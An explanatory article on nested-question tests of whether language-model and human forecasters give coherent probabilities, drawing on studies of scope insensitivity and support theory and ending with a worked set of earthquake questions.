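# Nested-question tests of whether a model's stated probabilities carry information

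## What the test asks and what it can show

A nested-question test checks whether a forecaster's stated probabilities carry any information. The forecaster may be a person or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The tester asks about one event several times, changing only the deadline or the threshold. For example, the questions might ask whether something will happen by 2030, by 2040 or by 2050, or whether a candidate will win by at least one point or by at least five. If the forecaster has a belief about the event, the answers should shift in a particular direction and by roughly a particular amount, and the tester checks whether they do. The tester doesn't need to know the outcome, so the method works even on questions that won't close for decades or will never close.

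In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The bot searched the news, summarised the results, weighed reasons for and against, and gave a probability. Its makers reported that on 177 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its probability was on the correct side of 50% in 87.7% of cases, against 87.0% for the site's human crowd. On a forum where they announced the bot, one reader asked it whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, before 2040 and before 2050. It returned 35%, 30% and 30%. The reader took this as a sign that the bot did not understand that an event is more likely to happen if given more time. Someone else objected that the numbers could make sense, since regulation might tighten in 2031 or peace might come in the 2030s. Someone pointed out in a third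 comment that the question's wording was "before 2040", not "during 2040".

### Why more time cannot make an event less likely

If Iran has a weapon before 2030, it has also had one before 2040 and before 2050. Each event contains the one before it, which is what makes the events nested; the three questions form a nested set, and each question is a variant. Now split "before 2040" into two parts that exclude each other: the first weapon arrives before 2030, or it arrives in the 2030s. Probabilities of mutually exclusive events add, so

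P(before 2040) = P(before 2030) + P(first weapon in the 2030s).

Probabilities can't be negative, so the left side can't be smaller than P(before 2030). The bot's first two answers are consistent only if the last term is −5%. Peace or tighter regulation can bring that term arbitrarily close to zero, but not below it.

The general rule, called monotonicity, is that if event A implies event B, A cannot be more probable than B. Raising the threshold in an "at least" question therefore cannot raise the probability. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an election as an example. Winning by at least 5% of the vote implies winning by at least 1%, so the 5% question cannot have the higher probability. According to the paper, forecasting systems built on language models now compete with expert human forecasters but still commonly break this rule, partly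 because people query them on each question separately.

A pair of answers that breaks monotonicity is an order violation. At least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, but nobody can tell which from the numbers alone. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. The model must then put the team's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more. With Iran, the 35% may be too high, the first 30% too low, or both.

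Staying in order is also all that logic requires of a nested set taken alone. The standard is coherence, which means that the stated probabilities agree with at least one probability distribution. If a forecaster says 20%, 35% and 60% for three successive deadlines, a matching distribution puts 20% before the first deadline, 15% between the first and the second, 25% between the second and the third, and 40% on later or never. The same construction works for any sequence that never falls. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti also described coherence in terms of betting. He showed that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no one who treats them as prices can place bets that profit whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this description, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) stresses the "if and only if". Once a set of answers passes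 a complete check of this kind, no further test of the same answers can show that the forecaster is incoherent. Testing further requires additional questions, such as an interval question about the 2030s alone.

### Staying in order and moving enough

A longer deadline can never lower the probability under monotonicity, and must raise it only if the event has some chance of first happening in the added time. So the bot's 30% for 2040 and 30% for 2050 are not an order violation, although they imply no chance that Iran's first weapon arrives in the 2040s. Equal answers are sometimes right. For example, the chance that a given candidate wins the November 2028 US presidential election should be the same whether the question closes in 2030 or 2031, since nothing relevant can happen in the extra year.

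In the extreme case, a forecaster answers 50% to every variant of every question and never commits an order violation. The answers are also coherent within each nested set, because they describe an event with a 50% chance of happening before the first deadline and no chance of happening between the first and the last. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They point out that a constant 50% also passes the check that the probabilities of a question and its negation sum to one, and the check that a reworded question gets the same number.

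The test checks two things about a set of answers. The first is whether the probabilities are in order, meaning that they never fall as the horizon (the time between the forecast and the deadline) gets longer. The tester can check this with arithmetic, without knowing anything about Iran. The second is whether the probabilities rise enough as the horizon lengthens, and to judge that the tester needs a view of the subject. A forecaster who sees a steady 5% chance each year until the event happens should say about 23% for five years, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Another, who thinks a weapons programme will either succeed soon or be abandoned, may say 30%, 33% and 34%. Both are reasonable. Even at the steady rate, doubling the horizon less than doubles the probability, so a forecast can rise enough without doubling.

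A small change in probability between nested questions is evidence against a forecaster only if the added time or range of values should clearly carry some probability. The evidence is stronger when the pattern recurs across many subjects, because an unusual but sincere view could explain one set of nearly equal probabilities, but such views could not easily explain fifty. People also often respond too weakly to the size or duration of what they judge, which is called scope insensitivity.

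### What "carry information" can mean

To say that a model's stated probabilities "carry information" can mean at least three things: that they depend on what was asked, that they reflect a state inside the model that deserves to be called a belief, or that readers can learn something about the world from them.

A nested set of questions tests whether a model's answer depends on the question. If the model gives the same probability for a one-year deadline as for a twenty-five-year one, on a subject where those years matter, then the deadline did not affect its answer. If the probabilities rise in a sensible pattern, the deadline at least made a difference. This is a modest finding, since a crude habit of giving larger numbers for later years would produce the same pattern. But a reader who cannot establish even this much has little reason to use the model's probabilities.

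Inferring a state inside the model takes more evidence. Andrews and Sarkar call coherence a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to a model's beliefs in any meaningful sense. Failure is just as hard to interpret. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, observe that a violation could mean that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the reported number doesn't represent them faithfully, or both. They suggest testing faithfulness separately, by rewording the question without changing its meaning. If the number stays stable and the violations remain, incoherent beliefs become a more likely explanation. They also found a weakness in this method. Confidence scores that are near certainty on almost everything look stable under rewording simply because they hardly ever change.

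A tester can either ask a language model to write out a probability or read off the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next word of its reply. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tried both on Qwen3.8-27B, using pairs of questions that asked whether a label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to one. The sums were off by an average of 0.122 for written probabilities, which tended to sum to more than one, and 0.293 for next-word probabilities, which tended to sum to less. If the model has a single belief behind both numbers, at least one of them is a poor measure of it.

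Some evidence suggests that a model's stated probabilities carry less information than its internal representations. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes extracting coherent probabilities from embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents a text internally, by imposing the rules of probability on them. The paper infers that a model may lose important information when it puts a judgment into words. If so, a model could fail a nested-question test even though its internal representations were more coherent than its answers. But because the method imposes the rules, the coherence of the recovered probabilities doesn't by itself show that the model held coherent beliefs beforehand. Greater accuracy in the recovered probabilities would be better evidence, and the paper reports that too.

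Stated probabilities can be coherent without carrying any information about the world, which can only be judged from outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% and is perfectly coherent about every event one could ask about.

### Coherence, calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Three other common forecasting measures can be computed only when outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events they put at 30% will occur. Discrimination is how much higher a forecaster's probabilities are for events that happen than for those that do not. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is coded 1 if the event happened and 0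 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

These measures can give very different results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, with one question about each. The first forecaster assigns every cardinal 1%. The second assigns 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Their results on the measures are as follows.

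| | 1% for everyone | 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence: sum over all 100 (should be 100%) | 100% | 97.5% |
| Calibration: stated against actual frequency | 1% against 1% | 10% against 20%; 0.5% against 0% |
| Discrimination: the new pope's figure minus the average of the others | 0 points | 9.1 points |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The first forecaster is coherent and perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about cardinals. The second is slightly incoherent and visibly miscalibrated, but its forecasts are the useful ones. It also has the better Brier score, though the margin looks tiny because almost every question in the set has the answer "no".

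A system's probabilities can also be calibrated but incoherent. Li and colleagues note that calibration averages over many cases, so a calibrated system can still, in a single case, put the chance that the evidence supports a claim at 0.7 and the chance that it does not at 0.6. A nested-question test finds such errors within one set of answers, but it cannot show which of the two forecasters in the conclave is better informed.

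### Why anyone wants a test without outcomes

The cleanest way to check forecasts against outcomes is to ask about the future and wait, which for the last of the Iran questions means waiting until 2050. Even short questions take months, and by then a developer may have replaced the model. Paleka and colleagues say in their work on consistency checks that long-range questions are also among those that matter most for decisions. They built a set of 3,000 checks on questions resolving in 2028 so that testers could compare forecasters on them immediately. Some subjects also have hardly any record to score against. For pandemics, their example, someone would have had to make the forecasts before 2020.

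The usual shortcut is backtesting, which means asking the model about past events as if from an earlier date. The selection of questions can give away answers. Paleka and colleagues compare it to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can only grade the answer if it is already yes. To avoid this, the researchers recommend keeping only questions for which evaluators could by now have verified every possible answer, which shrinks an already short supply. Search engines can also reveal information from after the cutoff date. When one critic of FiveThirtyNine searched for news of an Israeli attack on Iran with a cutoff of October 2023, the top result was an article that Google dated to August 2022 but that contained updates from April 2024.

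A model's training text may describe the outcome it is supposed to predict, and even a little of this leakage can greatly improve its score. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) model leakage as moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from what it would have been without the leak to the true outcome. This multiplies the error by (1 − *w*) and the squared error by (1 − *w*)², so a *w* of one half removes three quarters of the Brier penalty. Zhang and Stadie also prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate leakage from skill. The standard check compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, but it can indicate leakage where there is none. They took questions that had all resolved after the cutoffs and split them into earlier and later halves. Four of five leading models still showed the pattern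 that auditors read as leakage, because a model legitimately knows more about the period just after its training ends than about later ones. Backtests can still be corrected given one sound outside reference, such as a reliably known cutoff date or a comparable model that cannot have seen the outcomes.

A nested set avoids most of this, since its score depends only on the answers and the logical relations between the questions. Andrews and Sarkar applied their betting measure to stock returns two, five and ten years ahead as easily as to the next day's. Memory can still spoil the result, because, as they note, a model that had memorised the outcomes would show no incoherence at all. Asked about a past event under several deadlines, it would give 0% for each deadline before the date it remembers and 100% for the rest, which is perfectly coherent. A nested-question test of how a model forecasts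 therefore needs events that are still unresolved.

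## How people respond when the scope of a question changes

About twenty years before psychologists tested whether forecasters' answers changed with the scope of a question, economists were running similar tests that asked about money instead of probability. They also argued at length about how much an answer should change, a problem that also arises with forecasts.

### Paying to save birds

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil along an Alaskan coast that most Americans would never visit. Economists put a price on such losses using contingent valuation, a survey that asks people how much they would pay to prevent environmental harm. The method was still new, and according to Desvousges and colleagues (2010) in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*, first published in 1992, only two nationally prominent studies had used it to value changes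 in water quality. Neither had dealt with a major oil spill at sea.

Desvousges and colleagues tried the method on migratory waterfowl. They told shoppers in Atlanta that birds were dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and asked how much the shoppers would pay to have nets put over the ponds. Each person saw one of three versions of the questionnaire, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. The average for 200,000 birds was only a tenth higher than for 2,000, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Yet the largest programme would save 198,000 more birds than the smallest, so anyone who cares about the birds at all has some reason to value it more highly.

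The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, writing with Ilana Ritov and David Schkade in 1999, explained the result by arguing that the story makes people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. People then choose a dollar amount based on how strongly they feel about that bird. The number of birds plays almost no part in the image, so it has almost no effect on the amount. Kahneman and Shane Frederick later called the general process attribute substitution, in which people who face a hard question often answer an easier one that resembles it, usually without noticing.

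Forecasters do this too. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives an example from the Good Judgment Project, the research team he ran with Barbara Mellers, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. One question was whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. Some forecasters with strong views read this as asking whether Israel had killed Arafat. They were sure it had not, so they gave a low probability. The better forecasters saw that polonium could have got into the body in several ways and gave a higher probability, and the investigators did find polonium.

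### How large a response is large enough

The bird study became evidence in a costly dispute over contingent valuation. Exxon sponsored a symposium at which researchers attacked the method, while the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the government to write rules for assessing damage from spills. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics to advise on whether the method was reliable. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) endorsed it with conditions, including that answers respond adequately to the scope of the damage.

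Survey economists turned this condition into the scope test. They ask one group about a smaller good and another about a larger one, and the survey passes if the second group offers to pay reliably more. By the late 1990s, defenders of contingent valuation had collected about thirty surveys that passed. They also criticized the bird study because it questioned shoppers stopped in a mall, who have little time to think, and because its questionnaire described the three numbers of birds as shares of the whole population, "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Respondents who went by these percentages would have seen much less difference than there is between 2,000 and 200,000 birds.

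The complaint about percentages seems fair to me for that one study, but passing a scope test proves less than the defenders wanted it to.

 

A test of this kind checks only whether chance could explain the difference between two averages, and with enough respondents it will detect almost any difference. If individual offers have a standard deviation of $150, a survey with about 5,500 people per version would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between average offers of $80 and $88. A survey that found this difference would pass the test, even though people offered only 10% more for a hundred times as many birds.

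Four members of the NOAA panel, including Arrow and Solow, made this objection in 1994, when the agency proposed a rule that asked only for a detectable difference. They wrote that "plausible" would have been a better word than "adequate". A survey fails if its answers are implausibly unresponsive, and somebody has to judge that case by case rather than by formula, because economic theory does not require a household to pay in proportion to the number of birds. The household has a limited budget and may care more about the first thousand birds than about the last.

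The adding-up test is a stricter check. Researchers ask separate groups to value the parts of a programme and the whole of it, then compare the total for the parts with the figure for the whole. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train ran one on river and lake quality in 2015 and reported that the answers failed the test, because respondents valued the parts, in total, more than the whole. The economist John Whitehead replied that the failure depended on how one calculates average willingness to pay. They responded with a list of mistakes they said he had made. Whitehead (2024) concedes one of them, says correcting it leaves his conclusions unchanged, and defends eleven other supposed mistakes as mostly standard practice.

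Forecasts are easier to judge because budgets and diminishing returns don't apply to probabilities, and the parts must add up exactly to the whole, as with the Iran deadlines.

### Three months or six for Assad

In early 2012, soldiers were defecting from the Syrian army and fighting had reached the capital, but Bashar al-Assad's regime still had well-armed supporters and powerful allies in the region. Mellers and Tetlock randomly assigned forecasters to estimate how likely the regime was to fall within either three months or six. Kahneman predicted that the time frame would make no difference. He expected forecasters to weigh the arguments for and against the regime's survival, settle on a probability, and give the same one whatever the deadline.

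Ordinary forecasters said 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters, the project's name for its most accurate participants, said 15% and 24%. No one answered both versions, so the superforecasters could not have produced the rise by raising an earlier answer. Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who report these figures in their book *Superforecasting* (2015), suggest that the superforecasters had considered other possible deadlines without being asked to. If the risk were steady, 15% at three months would imply about 28% at six, a little more than the 24% they gave.

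The research behind this account appears in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a 2015 article by Mellers, Tetlock and ten others. The Assad question was an extreme case among several. On the others, ordinary forecasters did respond to scope, though less than they should have. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites the same article for the finding that superforecasters adjusted their probabilities to region and quantity as well as to time. The popular claim that ordinary people ignore deadlines altogether therefore rests on the most striking pair of numbers. The details of that pair also vary between tellings. In a 2015 talk, Tetlock gave the horizons as six and twelve months.

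The Assad numbers also cannot show whether the superforecasters did better because of talent, training or careful teammates. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project first selected the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, 60 people, and put them in five teams of twelve who could share information and criticise each other's reasoning. Some had also taken a training module of about 45 minutes on probability or on scenarios. Tetlock calls awareness of this family of errors an important part of forecaster training.

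### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

Attribute substitution explains why a deadline might drop out of a judgment. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, gives a formula for how that could happen. It starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. Write s(A) for the support of hypothesis A and s(B) for the support of its alternative. The judged probability of A is then

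P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory's main assumption is that unpacking a description into its parts can add support but cannot take it away. "Heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" brings more causes to mind than "a natural death" because the list reminds people of cases they would have overlooked. When Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of deaths in the United States, the average judgment was 58% for natural causes as a whole. The averages for the parts were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity.

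This applies naturally to deadlines, since "within six months" is a packed description of "within three months, or in the three months after that". Suppose the evidence that Assad will fall within three months has a support of 4, and the evidence that he will survive has a support of 6. The judged probability of his fall is then 4/10, or 40%. Suppose also that a forecaster asked only about months four to six would think of evidence with a support of 3, such as money running out or an ally losing patience. A forecaster who unpacked the six-month question would have 4 + 3 = 7 units of support for the fall and still 6 for survival, and would answer 7/13, or 54%.

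Most people don't unpack it. They read "will the regime fall?", think of the same defections and street fighting, and end up with support of perhaps 4.2, which gives a probability of 4.2/10.2, or 41%. Asked only about months four to six, the same people would say 3/9, or 33%. The two parts add up to 73%, against 41% for the whole. These levels of support are invented, but they show how someone can give nearly the same answer for both deadlines while believing the later months are dangerous.

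The theory also allows for people to rate a part as more probable than the whole that contains it, because a vivid part can bring more to mind than a bland whole. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how probable it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people within the year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher probability, 3.1% against 2.2%, although any flood that fits the second description also fits the first. Tetlock uses a version of this question in his talk and groups it with the birds and the Assad answers.

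Support theory describes people's judgments but doesn't settle whether the 41% or the 33% is mistaken. Tetlock and his co-authors offer a more specific reason why people neglect time. People who are asked for a probability often judge a propensity instead, such as how shaky a regime is or how badly a government wants a bomb. A regime's shakiness doesn't depend on whether the question covers three months or six, so people give the same number for both.

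### Seeing both versions at once

In both the bird study and the Assad experiment, each person saw only one version of the question, which makes insensitivity more likely. People can't easily tell whether 20,000 birds is a lot without another number to compare it with. In 1998, Christopher Hsee tested the effect of such a comparison by asking people what they would pay for a set of dinnerware. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups and eight saucers, of which nine were broken, so it had seven more intact pieces than the first. People who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered about $30 for the smaller and $32 for the larger.

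People who saw a single set reacted to whether it looked complete, which is easy to judge at a glance. When people saw the sets side by side, they could judge the number of usable pieces just as easily, and they valued the set with more usable pieces more highly. Comparison does not always help this much. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and 85% judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, even though they saw both statements together.

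Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, analyze forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also judged whether borders would change. Each forecaster gave all three horizons together, after reading a reminder that cumulative risk can never go down over time. Under these conditions, the average probability rose by 0.04 between five and ten years, and by another 0.08 between ten and twenty-five.

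To see whether forecasters adjusted enough, Tetlock and colleagues compared each answer with what a constant risk would imply. If the probability for one five-year period is *f*, the probability over *T* such periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A forecaster who starts at 0.2 should say 0.36 for ten years and 0.67 for twenty-five. With the reminder and the side-by-side format, forecasters generally moved in the right direction, but most who started at 0.1 or higher ended up below the formula. Tetlock and colleagues think the first estimate acted as an anchor from which people moved too little.

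Some of the shortfall may come from the answer scale, which ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Someone who believed the five-year risk was 6% had to report 0.1, and from 0.1 the formula gives 0.19 and 0.41 for the two longer periods. Under a constant risk, that person's true figures would be 12% and 27%, which round to 0.1 and 0.3. The answers would seem to rise too little even though the beliefs behind them fit the formula exactly. Because the events were so rare, many answers of 0.1 were probably rounded up. The scale also explains why the average rises look so small, since 65% of all the judgments were zero.

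### When nearly equal answers are right

The ordinary forecasters' answers could be reasonable. Suppose someone in early 2012 expected the battle for Damascus to settle matters within weeks. Either defections would snowball and the regime would collapse, or the army would clear the capital and end the rebellion for the time being. That person could reasonably give the regime a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six, because most of the risk comes at the start and the extra three months add only one percentage point.

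This can explain the whole group's answers only if the forecasters largely agreed. Random assignment means that the two groups should have held much the same views on average, so if their answers were coherent, the average probability for months four to six was about 1%. Because no one can give a probability below zero, at most one forecaster in ten could have put 10% or more on those months. Sampling error loosens this limit, because different people answered the two versions and a gap of one point could easily have come out as four or five. But the considerations in early 2012, such as armed supporters, regional allies and desertion from the army, do not look like ones that would expire after three months.

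Tetlock and colleagues consider the same defence for their long-range forecasts, that forecasters may have been right to stay below the formula because the risk of border changes rises and falls over time. They accept that this may hold for some periods of history but deny that it holds for 1997 to 2022. They reject it too quickly, because what happened after 1997 cannot show what forecasters in 1997 had reason to expect. The record on nuclear weapons actually fits a changing risk better. Two countries on the 1997 list became declared nuclear powers, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and none followed in the next sixteen years. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support a constant risk.

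An interval question would settle the matter for Assad. The tester asks a third group, drawn at random from the same forecasters, how likely the regime is to first fall in months four to six. The question should specify the probability as seen from today, so that the answer is comparable with the other two. If the third group says 1% or 2%, the defence holds and the flat answers were sincere. If it says 20%, the six-month group should have said about 60%, and its answer of 41% shows that it did not account for the added months.

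Answers between these are harder to interpret, because support theory predicts that people will overestimate the probability of any time window that a question singles out. A forecaster who expects a quick decision may still say 5% when asked specifically about the fourth to sixth months. A tester should therefore treat a gap of a few percentage points as inconclusive and look for large gaps.

Testers can also choose subjects to which the defence does not apply. In another session of the 2015 class, Tetlock asked the political scientist Robert Axelrod to imagine giving the same probability to being paralysed in a car accident in the next week and in the next year. Nobody thinks the danger of driving is concentrated in the coming week. Tetlock offered this as a sign of poor judgment, to support his view that accuracy requires coherence. Axelrod agreed that such answers were not the best possible,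 but said the forecaster "could still be pretty good".

Axelrod has a point, and the long-range study gives a reason for it. Adjusting too little for a longer period can offset an initial forecast that was too high. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a country will build a bomb within five years, but it never does. Under the compounding formula, the forecast for twenty-five years would be 97%, with a squared error of 0.94. A forecaster who raised it only to 60% would have a squared error of 0.36.

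## Writing the questions and putting them to the model

A forecaster with coherent beliefs can appear to violate the expected order if two variants differ in anything besides the deadline or the threshold. How the variants are presented matters as much as their wording, because the same model can look nearly perfect when given all of them together and plainly incoherent when given them one at a time.

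### Choosing the event and the variants

The tester starts from one forecasting question and writes copies that differ in a single respect. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) made ten nested sets this way in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They took questions from the public collection ForecastBench and gave each one six thresholds. One set asks whether the film *Spider-Man: Beyond the Spider-Verse* will score at least 90%, 92%, 93%, 95%, 96% or 98% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

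The tester can also vary the deadline or the breadth of a category instead of the threshold. "Will Poland's armed forces shoot down a Russian drone this year?" is narrower than the same question about Poland or Romania, which is narrower than the same question about any NATO member. Changing two things at once usually breaks the nesting. For example, neither "at least 5% by 2030" nor "at least 10% by 2040" implies the other, so a model can give either one the higher probability without contradicting itself.

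It also takes care to identify the narrower event, which has the higher threshold in an "at least" question and the lower threshold in a "below" question. Filbry and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro whether Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on any day in 2026, and it answered 80%. For $140 it answered 90%. Every close below $140 is also a close below $150, so this is an order violation, although a higher probability for the lower threshold would be consistent in an "at least" question.

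The variants should cover the range where the answer is uncertain. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve no. A nested set with deadlines one, two and three months away would draw three answers near zero, and all three could be right. To catch trivial questions, their system has a simple forecaster give every candidate a rough probability. A tester can do the same with a model that is not under test, then place the variants so that the expected answers run from perhaps 15% to 85%.

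Variants can also be too close together. Suppose a model's answers to the same question scatter with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If two variants should have probabilities two points apart, single answers to them will be in the wrong order about a third of the time. If they should be ten points apart, this happens about once in a hundred tries. The violations in the first case are real, but they come from scatter and are weak evidence about whether the model took in the threshold. The Spider-Man set, with thresholds at 92% and 93% and again at 95% and 96%, probably includes some violations of this kind.

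Five variants per set are usually enough. Answers about one film mostly reflect how the model handles that film, so the tester learns far more from fifty nested sets of five variants than from ten sets of twenty-five.

### Interval questions and controls

Flat answers pass the order check, so each nested set also needs an interval question. In a 2024 tournament for forecasting bots, Metaculus asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion on September 29, whether it would exceed $2 trillion, and whether it would land between the two. The last two probabilities should add up to the first.

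On average across such questions, the parts came to 1.02 times the whole for a team of ten professional forecasters and 1.24 times the whole for the team of the best bots. At the bots' ratio, a bot that gave 50% to the value exceeding $1.5 trillion would give the two parts a total of 62%. Most individual bots did much worse. Their answers to the two "more than" questions could still have been in the right order, in which case a test without the interval question would have missed the problem.

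Metaculus treats the excess as scope insensitivity, meaning that the bots didn't lower their probabilities enough for the narrower events. Support theory offers another possible explanation. People overestimate the probability of an interval that a question singles out, and a model trained on human writing may do so too.

Control variants are versions of a question that should get the same answer as the original. They can be paraphrases, or the original question with an irrelevant number nearby, such as a remark about the charge left in someone's phone. The tester uses them to measure how much the model's answers move when they shouldn't, and compares the main result with that. If a remark about a phone shifts an answer by eight percentage points, a rise of six points between two deadlines is weak evidence that the model responded to the deadline.

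### Wordings that create false violations

Dates cause the most obvious trouble, as the confusion between "before 2040" and "during 2040" in the Iran questions suggests. "By 2040" also leaves open whether 2040 itself counts. A forecaster may coherently give a 30% chance that something happens before 2030 and a 4% chance that it first happens in 2040. A tester who meant the second question to cover the whole period up to 2040 would record a 26-point violation.

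Metaculus tells its question writers to state the date explicitly, and its *Question Approval Checklist* also requires absolute dates in place of phrases like "in this century" or "after the opening of this question". Metaculus gives two example phrasings, one asking for the value of something *on* January 1, 2040, and the other asking whether something happens *before* that date. Only the second kind nests when the date changes. An army that holds 75% of a region at the end of October may have lost some of it by the end of December, so a model can consistently give a lower probability for December. Questions about the value on a single date still nest when they differ only in the threshold.

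The prompt should also state today's date. A model that has to guess the date may start the horizon in the wrong year, and its guess may vary between sessions. Bosse and colleagues gave their models the date of the background research, even when the forecast came later.

Changes to resolution criteria are harder to spot because the two versions of a question often sound alike. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, and it helps to check paraphrases with that comparison in mind. In one of Filbry and colleagues' ten pairs of supposedly equivalent questions, the first is whether Nvidia's share price will "close below" $100 on any day, and the second is whether it will "dip under" $100 at least once. The price can dip during the day and recover by the close, so the second event is broader and should get the higher probability.

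Another pair of questions asks whether federal courts will "block" certain restrictions on mail-in ballots or "strike down" them. A court can block a rule for a few months without striking it down. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 30% to blocking and 35% to striking down, which is wrong even on the strict reading, since a court that strikes down a rule has also blocked it. If the two numbers had been swapped, the model would have been right, but the test would still have counted an error.

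Negated questions can be flawed in the same way. Filbry and colleagues paired the question of whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as head of Tesla before 2027 with whether he will still hold the post on January 1, 2027. If he resigned, both answers would be no, so the two probabilities can correctly add up to less than one. Most of their pairs are sound, however, and such flaws cannot explain the larger errors. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave 15% to China blockading or quarantining Taiwan by a certain date and 80% to China not doing so.

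A question becomes ambiguous when the quantity it covers has already passed the threshold. In one of the ten nested sets, the questions are whether Bitcoin's price will exceed various levels, from $80,000 to $120,000, "at any point before 2027". They give no starting date, and Bitcoin had already traded above $120,000 in 2025, so the correct probability for every variant, read literally, is 100%. If a model reads the $120,000 question literally but takes the $80,000 question to be about the coming months, its answers will appear to violate monotonicity, although each is sensible on its own reading. Adding "after today" to the questions removes the problem.

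A question's premise can also be out of date. Bosse and colleagues found that language models writing questions without web research would ask, for example, whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when the agency had already moved it to 2026. Every deadline before the new launch date should then get a probability near zero, so a model is correct to give nearly the same probability for each of them.

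Testers who generate questions in bulk need a way to filter out these problems. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write the linked questions and computed the resolution dates by rule. They then used a separate model call to reject groups whose criteria did not match, such as a "negation" that was not quite the opposite of the original. Bosse and colleagues checked 14,073 draft questions for quality, ambiguity and resolvability, then removed duplicates, which left 1,499. An expert who examined 100 of these still judged that three could not be properly resolved. A person can also check a nested set quickly by hand, by trying to describe an outcome in which the narrower question resolves yes and the broader one no. If such an outcome exists, however unlikely, the wording needs repair.

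### A complete nested set

The set below asks about very large earthquakes. Between 1900 and 2025 the world had five of magnitude 9.0 or higher, about one every 25 years, which corresponds to a chance of roughly 4% a year. Every question begins with the same text:

> Today is December 15, 2026. All dates are in UTC. An earthquake's magnitude is the one listed in the US Geological Survey's catalogue 30 days after it occurs. Reply with one number between 0 and 1, to three decimal places.

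The five variants then have the form "Will at least one earthquake of magnitude 9.0 or higher occur anywhere on Earth on or after January 1, 2027 and before [deadline]?"

| Question | What changes | Answer at a steady 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | before January 1, 2032 | 18% |
| Variant 2 | before January 1, 2037 | 34% |
| Variant 3 | before January 1, 2047 | 56% |
| Variant 4 | before January 1, 2062 | 76% |
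| Variant 5 | before January 1, 2077 | 87% |
| Interval question | "Will the first earthquake of magnitude 9.0 or higher on or after January 1, 2027 occur on or after January 1, 2037 and before January 1, 2047?" | 22% |
| Control: paraphrase of variant 2 | "Is the world going to have one or more earthquakes of magnitude 9.0 or above in the ten years from January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2036?" | 34% |
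| Control: irrelevant number | variant 2, preceded by "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." | 34% |

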